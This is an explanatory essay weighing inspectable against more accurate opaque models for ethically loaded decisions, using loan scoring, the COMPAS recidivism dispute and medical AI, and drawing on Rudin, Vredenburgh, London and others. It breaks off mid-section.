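# Choosing a Weaker but Inspectable Model for Ethically Loaded Decisions

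## The choice and the terms it turns on

A lender that automates its loan approvals must choose between two models it has built from the same repayment records. The first is a points score, which assigns a few points for each answer to four questions and uses a table to convert the total into a risk of default. The second is a set of several hundred small decision trees whose outputs a computer adds together. On past applicants, the trees rank the eventual defaulters slightly better. Anyone in the credit department can calculate the points score by hand and challenge the result, but not even the people who built the trees can follow how they turn an application into a risk.

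Hospitals deciding which patients to see first, agencies deciding who gets a benefit and platforms deciding which posts to remove all face a choice between a weaker but inspectable model and a stronger opaque one. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model on real cases and answers for the results. An inspectable model is one whose full decision logic a competent person can read and check. An opaque model is too large or tangled for anyone to follow from input to output, even with full access to it. Researchers more often write "interpretable" and "black box", but the second term is loose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for people to understand and to functions that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because a company can end it by publishing the model,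 even if the model is too complicated for anyone to follow.

### What the models look like inside

The lender's points score might look like this invented one:

| Question | Points if yes |
| --- | --- |
| Missed a payment in the past year? | 3 |
| Using more than 80% of available credit? | 2 |
| Less than a year in the current job? | 1 |
| An account in good standing for five years or more? | −1 |

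The rest of the model converts the total into a risk of default: −1 means 5%, 0 means 10%, 1 means 15%, 2 means 25%, 3 means 35%, 4 means 50%, 5 means 65% and 6 means 80%. Doctors use similar scores. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CHADS2, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation: two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. People used to write such scores from expertise or by rounding off the numbers in a statistical model. The FasterRisk software picks both the questions and the points from data in minutes.

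A small decision tree applies its tests in order. It might first approve any applicant who hasn't missed a payment in the past year, then decline the remaining applicants whose credit use is above 80% and approve the rest. Rudin gives a similar model, a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

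An additive model has more room to fit the data. It sums one readable curve per input:

log-odds of default = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(loan amount) + f₃(credit use) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the software converts the sum back into a probability. Each curve works as a lookup table. The one for income might add 0.5 below $25,000, add 0.2 from there to $50,000, subtract 0.2 up to $100,000 and subtract 0.4 above that. A reviewer can plot the curve and check whether its shape makes sense. The modern form is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced in *InterpretML*. It builds the curves through many tiny corrections, cycling through the inputs one at a time, and can also include terms for a few pairs of inputs.

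Terms for pairs of features are harder to read than terms for single features. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained an EBM on records from the loan platform Lending Club and found sensible curves for income and for loan amount. But the term combining the two assigned higher risk to people with small loans and high salaries than to people with large loans and low salaries. The team could see this pattern in the model, though it makes no financial sense.

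Whether a person can inspect a model depends as much on its size as on its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test, which is that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of terms fails this test, and so does a very deep tree. The Lending Club data had 87 inputs. A person can read 87 curves one at a time but not all at once, and the team eventually kept ten.

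Gradient-boosted trees, the lender's other option, also consist of small trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe the best-known version. Each leaf holds a number. An application reaches one leaf in each tree, and the model's output is the sum of those leaves' numbers, perhaps +0.08 from the first tree, −0.03 from the next, and so on through 500 trees. In training, the software adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error as much as possible. Any single tree is easy to read, but different trees may combine different variables, such as income and then credit use, or credit use and then the age of the credit file. Income therefore turns up in hundreds of places, with a different effect in each. These combinations are also the source of the extra accuracy. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that boosted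 trees can let heavy credit use count differently depending on the applicant's payment history, which a conventional scorecard does not do.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the sums to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. A small network for loans may have thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Almost none of them correspond to anything a credit officer could name.

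### What "weaker" means

In this invented example, both of the lender's models have scored ten past applicants, three of whom defaulted. The lender declines anyone whose estimated risk of default is 40% or more.

| Applicant | Points | Risk, points score | Risk, boosted trees | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 80% | 90% | defaulted |
| B | 5 | 65% | 70% | defaulted |
| C | 4 | 50% | 60% | repaid |
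| D | 3 | 35% | 50% | repaid |
| E | 2 | 25% | 25% | repaid |
| F | 1 | 15% | 45% | defaulted |
| G | 0 | 10% | 20% | repaid |
| H | 0 | 10% | 15% | repaid |
| I | −1 | 5% | 10% | repaid |
| J | −1 | 5% | 5% | repaid |

The usual measure of performance is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case is one where the event being predicted happens, here default. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three defaulters and seven repayers make 21 pairs. The points score ranks the defaulter higher in 18 of them, for an AUC of 0.86, and the trees do so in 19, for 0.90. The performance gap is how much better the best opaque model does than the best inspectable one on the same task and measure. If these two models are the best of their kinds, the gap is about 0.05, all from one pair, F and E.

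Accuracy at a threshold is the share of decisions that are correct once the lender has fixed a cutoff. At 40%, both models get eight of ten right, but they make different mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here the people who repaid, whom the model flags anyway. It is one in seven for the points score (C) and two in seven for the trees (C and D). The trees also catch F, whom the points score misses. The lender will probably accept that trade, since a missed default costs it far more than a wrongly predicted one, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) notes. But D, who would have repaid, is refused a loan. At a 65% cutoff, the two models make identical decisions on all ten applicants, so the better AUC gives the lender no advantage.

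Calibration is how closely estimated risks match actual outcomes. Three defaults occurred in the ten cases, and the points score's estimates add up to 3.0 while the trees' add up to 3.9. Ten cases are far too few to judge by, but the calculation is the same for ten thousand. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares three versions of one model that have the same ranking and the same accuracy (0.769 at a cutoff of 50%) but whose probabilities differ in quality. Calibration matters wherever the deployer uses the probability itself, for instance to set an interest rate. According to *Man and machine* (2026), very few studies that validate risk scores used in the courts report a calibration measure.

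AUC also has a subtler defect. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) discusses Hand's 2009 objection that AUC averages over possible cutoffs but weights them differently for different models. Approving everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, for example, might mean accepting the top 60% of applicants under one model and the top 40% under another. The model with the higher AUC can therefore be the worse one for the policy a lender uses. Defenders of AUC reply that the problem disappears if the cutoff is the score of a randomly chosen applicant. That is a fair mathematical point, but a lender that knows its costs has no reason to choose a cutoff that way.

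The claim that an inspectable model is "weaker" means little without a task, a measure and a population. Results in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) imply that boosted trees beat logistic regression, the standard statistical scorecard, by about 0.056 AUC on a Taiwanese credit-default dataset and 0.019 on survey data from four East African countries. The African task was to predict who has a bank account rather than who defaults, so both the task and the population differed. The gap also depends on which inspectable model is used. On the Lending Club data, Schwartz and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for the EBM, without much tuning of any of them. A lender that tried only logistic regression would conclude that it had to give up some predictive performance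 to get an inspectable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven inspectable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking among them, so there is no clear first choice to try.

### Four kinds of transparency

People who ask for a "transparent" model may want any of four things, and getting one doesn't guarantee the others.

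People who ask for an inspectable model may want to read its logic to learn how it would treat any applicant, or they may want to know why it refused a particular person. With a points score, reading the logic also explains the refusal, because the declined applicant can see which lines lost them points. With boosted trees, someone has to run a separate method afterward, such as SHAP or LIME, to produce a post-hoc explanation.

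Access to code or weights is also distinct from interpretability. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) observes that even experts may be unable to predict an algorithm's behaviour from its source code, and anyone can download an open neural network without understanding it any better. Conversely, Rudin judges from the documentation for COMPAS that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

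Finally, people may want to know the model's tested error rates, ideally broken down by group. Testers can measure these for any model, however opaque, if they know the true outcomes. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) would require, at a minimum, disclosure of false positive and false negative rates by group for socially important decisions, because publishing them reveals no legitimate trade secret and doesn't help anyone game the system. They suggest that policymakers might well ban further use of a model if its deployer claims to have no such figures.

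Which of these a person needs depends on their role. A developer needs the logic and the code to find and fix problems. A front-line user, such as a loan officer or a judge, needs an explanation of the case at hand and enough of the logic to know what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it. An auditor can start with error rates by group and then demand access where the figures look bad, which is roughly the staged procedure Cofone and Strandburg propose.

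The person affected needs a reason specific enough to check and contest. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, warns that the person who receives an explanation may not be the one who benefits from it, and recalls a 1970s experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in, compared with 93% when they gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), about as many as when they gave a real one. A deployer could similarly soothe declined applicants with an empty explanation.

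### Which decisions are ethically loaded

An ethically loaded decision allocates a serious benefit or burden to a person who may have a claim to fair treatment and to reasons. Decisions about loans, hospital beds, welfare payments and the removal of someone's speech all fit. A wrong air-quality forecast can hurt thousands of people, but it doesn't fit because it doesn't choose between claimants. Most automated decisions are not ethically loaded. If a shop's recommendation model is opaque and slightly better, the shop should use it. European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them.

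In ethically loaded decisions, a model's test score leaves out part of what the deployer owes people. Lipton's example is hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can't directly optimise a model for the last two. He adds that a good AUC offers little assurance that the resulting decisions are acceptable.

There are three main views on what the deployer should then do. The first is that it should use the inspectable model, because people can find its faults and give true reasons for its decisions, often with little loss of accuracy. The second is that it should use the more accurate model, because every extra error affects someone and careful testing can establish whether a model is safe and fair without anyone inspecting how it works. The third is that it can keep the opaque model and add explanations afterwards, and so have both accuracy and reasons.

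## The case for the inspectable model

Two separate arguments support using the inspectable model. The first is that people can find and fix its faults, so it may do less harm in use than an opaque model that scored slightly better in testing. The second is about what a deployer owes the people it makes decisions about, and this argument would apply even if both models did equally well.

### Rudin's argument from outcomes

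Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people usually assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing one. Her example is a 2016 chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that depicts a smooth trade-off but has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She finds that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as income or number of arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones once the data are properly prepared. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants were told to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which matched the performance of the opaque entries and won a prize.

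Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can misdescribe it. If the explanation reproduced the model's calculations exactly, the deployer could use it instead of the model. So the two must differ somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

Errors in the data can also be harder to notice when a model is opaque. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. The example is weaker than she suggests, because the researchers who built the network noticed the problem, but it does show that a model can learn something absurd and still predict well.

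Her last premise is that people can correct an inspectable model. She draws on her own work in New York City, where her team tried to predict electrical failures such as manhole fires from messy records, some more than a century old. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The bigger gains came from reading the models, discussing them with the power company's engineers, and repairing the data or changing the question. Rudin concludes that interpretability can make the final model more accurate. That is plausible, but the evidence is one project with an expert team, and no second team tried the same job with an opaque model.

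### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dispute over it began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrest records. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica then used a regression to adjust for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. It said this test isolated the effect of race.

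Rudin objects to using that regression to draw conclusions about how COMPAS works. The reporters fitted the regression, a simple model, to the outputs of a secret one, so it was a post-hoc explanation and could be wrong in all the ways such explanations can.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the real formula. The company's guide gives an equation in which the score falls in a straight line with age, and only age and age at first arrest can lower it. If that is right, the lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no earlier record, and a plot of those scores should show the effect of age alone. The plot was a curve. In the violence score, the age term falls by about 0.6 between 18 and 21, then takes seven more years to fall by the same amount. ProPublica's regression had put everyone under 25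 in one group. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. A regression that treats age this crudely can attribute a difference to race when it comes from age.

After subtracting the age curve, the team found that knowing a defendant's race barely helped to predict the rest of the score. For general reoffending, the best method's typical error fell only from 0.521 to 0.506. The team hypothesizes that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once you account for age and criminal record. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), that ProPublica's statistics were faulty. But Rudin's team had none of the defendants' answers about work, education or drug use, which may well be correlated with race. No outsider can check which account of the formula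 is right.

The company replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description, and that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its logic. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer that this access doesn't extend to defendants, and that anyone reading an equation in an official guide would take it literally.

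ProPublica's finding about false positives still holds, because errors can be counted without the formula. Rudin and colleagues respond that a one-line rule predicting arrest for everyone aged 24 or under also has a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants. They add that a simple model of age and prior offences is as unequal as COMPAS on this measure. Replacing COMPAS with an inspectable model would therefore leave the disparity in place, but everyone could see that it comes from using age and criminal record, and could argue about whether courts should use them.

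The three-rule list that Rudin offers as an alternative came from software called CORELS. The software looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data it found the best possible list, and proved that it was the best, in under a minute. This matters because older software for building rules and trees used shortcuts, so when it produced a poor model nobody could tell whether a better one existed.

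Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is not very impressive, however. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly only 63.6% of the time. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues also criticise researchers for treating these data as a benchmark while ignoring the complexities of criminal justice. Rudin's better evidence is the finding that opaque machine-learning models do no better than simple ones on several sets of reoffending data. She and her colleagues value the rule list as an example of a model that people can see and criticise, but they don't recommend that courts use it.

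COMPAS is also better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. If the company had published even a very complicated model, reporters could have run it on invented defendants who differed only in age and seen how age affected the score.

### Typing errors

A clerk who mistypes an answer on a form changes the score, and this is more likely on longer forms. Rudin points out that if a score needs 130 entries and 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

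The company disputes the number of inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items on the questionnaire assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. With 26 inputs, 23% of forms would contain an error, compared with 3% for the three inputs in the rule list (age, sex and prior offences). The correction therefore invalidates Rudin's original figure but not the argument for short models.

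*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) reports that a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez because of his high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the inputs. But the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had changed his score, and nobody corrected the mistake. He went back to the board with the same score and eventually won parole.

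Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores. One man with 22 arrests and charges including armed robbery had the lowest possible violence score. They suspect input errors but cannot confirm them. Some of these cases may instead be errors in the researchers' data, since ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found 3.75% were wrong.

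Typing errors can still affect an inspectable model. Rudin's team describes a California case in which someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple, public score. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. But a simple score has fewer entries to get wrong, and anyone who spots an error can work out how it changed the total.

### The rule Rudin proposes

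Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an inspectable one performs equally well. A company that sold an opaque model could then be liable if someone produced an equally accurate inspectable one. She recognises that this would hurt companies that profit from secrecy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to build a model and release it to the public. She admits that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

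This rule applies only when the performance gap is zero, so it never requires anyone to accept a weaker model. A deployer whose opaque model is better by 0.005 AUC could argue that the rule doesn't apply. A regulator would have to decide how small a gap counts as zero, and how hard a deployer must look for a good inspectable model before claiming that there isn't one.

Rudin's weaker proposal is that anyone introducing an opaque model must report how accurate inspectable methods are on the same task. Courts, customers and journalists could then judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the opacity. But the deployer has an incentive to build a poor comparison model. A lender with the Lending Club data, for example, could report only logistic regression and omit the EBM that beat XGBoost. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep deployers honest, which seems optimistic unless outsiders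 can get the data and build their own inspectable models. Even so, the reporting rule is more useful than the ban for the hard cases, because it shows the size of the accuracy gap.

### What people are owed

Rudin's argument would fail if opaque models produced better results in practice. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to want explanations even if they don't improve predictions. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Justifying a right requires showing that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

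She calls this interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet them, and challenge mistakes. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare agencies and employers. In 2009, for instance, Washington, D.C. adopted a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers. The city fired some of them partly because of their scores, and they could find no one able to tell them why.

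Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness isn't enough without an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs, took personality tests, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they are unlikely to realise that they have grounds to object unless someone tells them why an employer thinks a test result is relevant to the job.

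Vredenburgh therefore argues that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. The first gives the rules and the main reasons for them, so that people can object. The second describes what people generally have to do to get the result they want, so that they can plan. She would also provide free experts to help, much as a caseworker helps someone claim benefits. Seth Lazar makes a related argument on behalf of the public as a whole in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use power, and to challenge it.

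### A readable model or a readable policy?

Vredenburgh mostly requires only a readable policy, and she explicitly allows an institution to decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules. In one of her examples, the Australian government used software to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker who earned, say, $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could contest false debts without knowing exactly how the software had handled their own case.

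But a general description is less helpful for planning. In the invented loan example, applicant C's four points were too many for a loan. Suppose they came from a missed payment (3 points), using more than 80% of the available credit (2 points) and an old account in good standing (−1). C can see that getting credit use below 80% would reduce the total to two points and the risk to 25%, which is low enough for a loan. A lender using boosted trees could truthfully tell C that credit use matters, but it couldn't give a general rule for how much, because the effect might depend on C's payment history and several other things.

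People can sometimes contest a decision without a readable model. Rodríguez knew which input was wrong, so he only needed someone to correct it and run the software again, which would have worked however complicated the software was. A readable model becomes necessary when the complaint is about the logic, for example that the model penalises people for something irrelevant.

Vredenburgh's position also contains a tension, because she says that false explanations are useless or harmful but accepts that a simplified account of a complex model can be false. Her answer depends on the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. If it distributes benefits such as jobs, she would accept a more abstract explanation, provided all competitors are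 equally well informed. The right to explanation therefore supports an inspectable model for punishment and welfare payments, but often supports only a published policy elsewhere.

### When accuracy costs lives

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that warn of sepsis, and the opaque one would save ten more patients a year. Vredenburgh holds that a right must impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The ten patients could certainly reject theirs, since losing your life is a far stronger complaint than not understanding an alert. Vredenburgh herself says that a blanket ban on complex procedures would be too burdensome.

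Vredenburgh's argument also fits a sepsis alert poorly. Nobody arranges their life to meet a sepsis model's criteria, and an alert for one patient doesn't usually take anything from another. Donated organs are different, because a patient who is passed over may die and has a strong claim to know why. Those stakes make an explanation more important, but they also make each prediction error worse. Her method doesn't specify how many deaths an explanation is worth, and it is hard to see how the number could be more than very small. Even with an opaque model, the hospital can still publish what the model predicts, how the prediction affects a patient's priority and how to appeal.

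### Rudin's position since 2025

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, is more specific about where the outcomes argument applies. She divides prediction problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one loses a job. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. She argues that noise leaves many different models about equally good, and that some of them are likely to be simple. She concedes that enormously complex neural networks dominate vision and language, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't."

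She has kept to this view. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, reports that in an April keynote she said the supposed trade-off is often simply wrong. An August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), covers why she thinks we don't need black boxes. By her distinction, inspectable models should do well on loans and bail but may not on X-rays and written posts. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse her position for medicine but grant that simple scores may be less accurate on complex data.

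The outcomes argument is weakest where the inspectable model really does perform worse, because inspection then has to prevent more harm than the extra errors cause. Rudin's evidence that it does is mainly her experience in New York and a few striking cases. In one of those, the California murder, the score was readable but nobody caught the error in time. Rudin also acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts who can build a good inspectable model, so it helps them little that one probably exists.

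The right to explanation has a different problem when the weaker model wrongly rejects an applicant whom the stronger one would have accepted. The lender can explain the decision clearly and truthfully, but it applied its rule correctly, so the applicant has no mistake to appeal. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. A lender that uses a points score can answer the objection about extraction, because the score itself shows how the decision was made. The argument about outcomes is harder to answer, since the rejected applicant might well prefer the loan to an explanation.

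## The case for the more accurate model

The case for the more accurate model starts from errors such as a missed tumour, which harms the patient however clearly the hospital can explain it. Its best-known defender, the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London, argued in 2019 that medicine should rank tested reliability above explanation. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) proves a theorem that challenges the idea that simple rules, even if less accurate, are at least fairer.

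### London's argument from medicine

London's opponents hold that an expert should be able to justify a recommendation by saying what causes what. A structural engineer can justify a thicker beam in a bridge by calculating the load and showing that a thinner one would fail. London thinks this standard is reasonable in engineering, where people know the causes almost completely, but says medicine rarely meets it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it does. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) adds paracetamol and MRI scanners to the list. The scanner is a poor example, because physicists understand it even if the doctor doesn't.

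When doctors did have a causal explanation, it was often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London argues that the trials were more reliable than the theories that led to them.

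He adds that a doctor's own judgement is opaque. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than the people in a trial, so the doctor has to guess how well the trial's result applies to them, and may be unable to say what the guess is based on. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the everyday example of people recognising a handwritten number without being able to explain how they did it.

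London wants more evidence than a good test score before hospitals trust a model. He wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks on which someone has shown it to be reliable. Developers would test it on several datasets and then in a trial against usual care, measuring results that matter to patients, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. A model that accurately predicts who will die under current treatment would need a separate test before anyone used it to decide who gets treated.

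### The charge of "lethal prejudice"

In the most quoted line in this debate, London also argued that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that without concrete assurance of some benefit that offsets the risk, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the full sentence, but its abstract shortens it to the claim that prioritising interpretability may be a lethal prejudice. The omitted words limit London's charge. It doesn't apply to a hospital that chooses an inspectable model because it is equally accurate, which Rudin thinks is common, or to one with good evidence that its doctors get better results with the inspectable model.

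Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and the opaque model finds 92 of them while the inspectable one finds 88. If the two models raise equally many false alarms, choosing the inspectable one means missing four more cancers. Anyone who recommends it has to explain what patients gain in return from the hospital's ability to read the model.

Ordinary people seem to agree with London about medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. This also suggests that people may want more interpretability from a lender or a court.

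### Hinton's surgeon

Hinton posed the best-known thought experiment in favor of the more accurate model. *All Boxes Are Black*, a February 2020 blog post, quotes it in full. Hinton asks readers to suppose they have cancer and must choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asks, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

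Most people would presumably say no, and they would be right, because ten more patients in every hundred would survive. But the example is about a ban, and someone can oppose a ban while still thinking a particular hospital should choose an inspectable model. The example also compares the AI with a human surgeon, whose skill nobody can fully inspect either. A closer comparison would use two AI surgeons, an opaque one with a cure rate of perhaps 90% and an inspectable one with a rate of perhaps 89%.

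Hinton also takes the cure rate as given. In practice the deployer has only an estimate from past cases, and the main worry about an opaque model is that this estimate may be wrong for the next patients. The data scientist Vicki Boykis made a similar point by changing the choice to one between two badly maintained computer systems. Peter Wang, then head of the software company Anaconda, sided with Hinton, replying that everyone who takes a pill already weighs the chances of a cure against those of complications. Wang's reply works only if someone has measured those chances as carefully for the model as for the pill.

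### What drug trials test

In a randomised drug trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the drug, then compare how the two groups fare. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a large difference is very likely due to the drug. Trials of this kind support the use of lithium. Researchers usually test a predictive model by running it on old records and comparing its predictions with what happened. This measures how often the model was right, but not whether patients did better because a doctor saw its predictions.

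*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque models, treats London's analogy as the best objection to its position. It also considers the further objection that a model trained on a huge dataset rests on evidence at least as reliable as lithium's trials. But a larger dataset doesn't replace randomisation. If doctors have mostly given a treatment to healthier patients, the records will make it look better than it is, however many there are.

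London can answer this, since he asks for trials himself. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) similarly favours testing opaque models over explaining them, and recommends randomised trials where the risks are high. But deployers seldom run these trials. Hatherley and colleagues observed in 2023 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical systems benefit patients. London's argument therefore supports an opaque model that has passed a trial much more than one that only has a high AUC. An inspectable model needs a trial too, because a doctor can read a model and still not know whether using it helps anyone.

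Outside medicine, even the ordinary test is incomplete. A lender can't find out whether the applicants its model rejects would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

### How doctors use the model

A diagnostic model helps a patient only if the doctor responds well to its output. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model may therefore do more good if doctors can understand it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts and people who have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque.

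The cancer example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose doctors follow up 95% of the inspectable model's correct alerts but only 80% of the opaque model's. The inspectable model then leads to about 84 treated cancers (88 × 0.95) and the opaque one to about 74 (92 × 0.80). The opaque model does better only if doctors act on at least 91% of its correct alerts. These figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues don't cite a trial in which a less accurate model did better for this reason. There is also some evidence in the other direction, since *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that people using explainable models seem worse at catching major errors.

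Hatherley and colleagues also argue that some doctors don't want maximum accuracy. In interviews by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. For that job, knowing why the system picked an area may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for readable systems is just a prejudice, designers have reason to accommodate it, because a system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. This is sensible advice for a designer who can't change doctors' minds, but a hospital may be able to change them by training its staff or showing them the model's record. It should try that before accepting more missed cancers.

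Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase "lethal prejudice" to the opposite view, saying that a preference for accurate opaque systems may itself be one. But they reject only a blanket preference for accuracy, just as London rejected only a blanket preference for simplicity. Both sides care about what happens to patients, and a trial comparing doctors who use one model with doctors who use the other would settle most of their disagreement. That leaves the question of which model to use before anyone has run the trial.

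Some critics think a trial can't settle whether to use an opaque model. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), by Sparrow and Hatherley, argues that medicine is also a relationship between people, and that an opaque model deprives patients of answers to important questions about their treatment. London could reply that a doctor prescribing lithium can say only that it has worked for similar patients, and that a doctor using a well-tested model can say the same. That is a good reply for treatment decisions, but a weaker one when a hospital gives a scarce resource to one patient and denies it to another. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that accuracy alone doesn't make such an allocation procedurally fair.

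*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses disputes over withdrawing treatment that doctors consider hopeless. It accepts that better predictions may make up for a model's opacity, but notes that these disputes often arise because doctors weren't open about whether their reason was that the treatment wouldn't work or that it cost too much. A hospital can be open about its reasons whichever model it uses.

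### Why simple rules can be unfair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that simplicity can harm a disadvantaged group. This matters because people sometimes accept a less accurate rule, expecting it to be fairer or at least easier to check for bias. In their setup, every applicant has a list of features and belongs to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A function f gives each applicant's true value to the decision-maker, such as the chance of repaying a loan. This value depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same value whatever their group.

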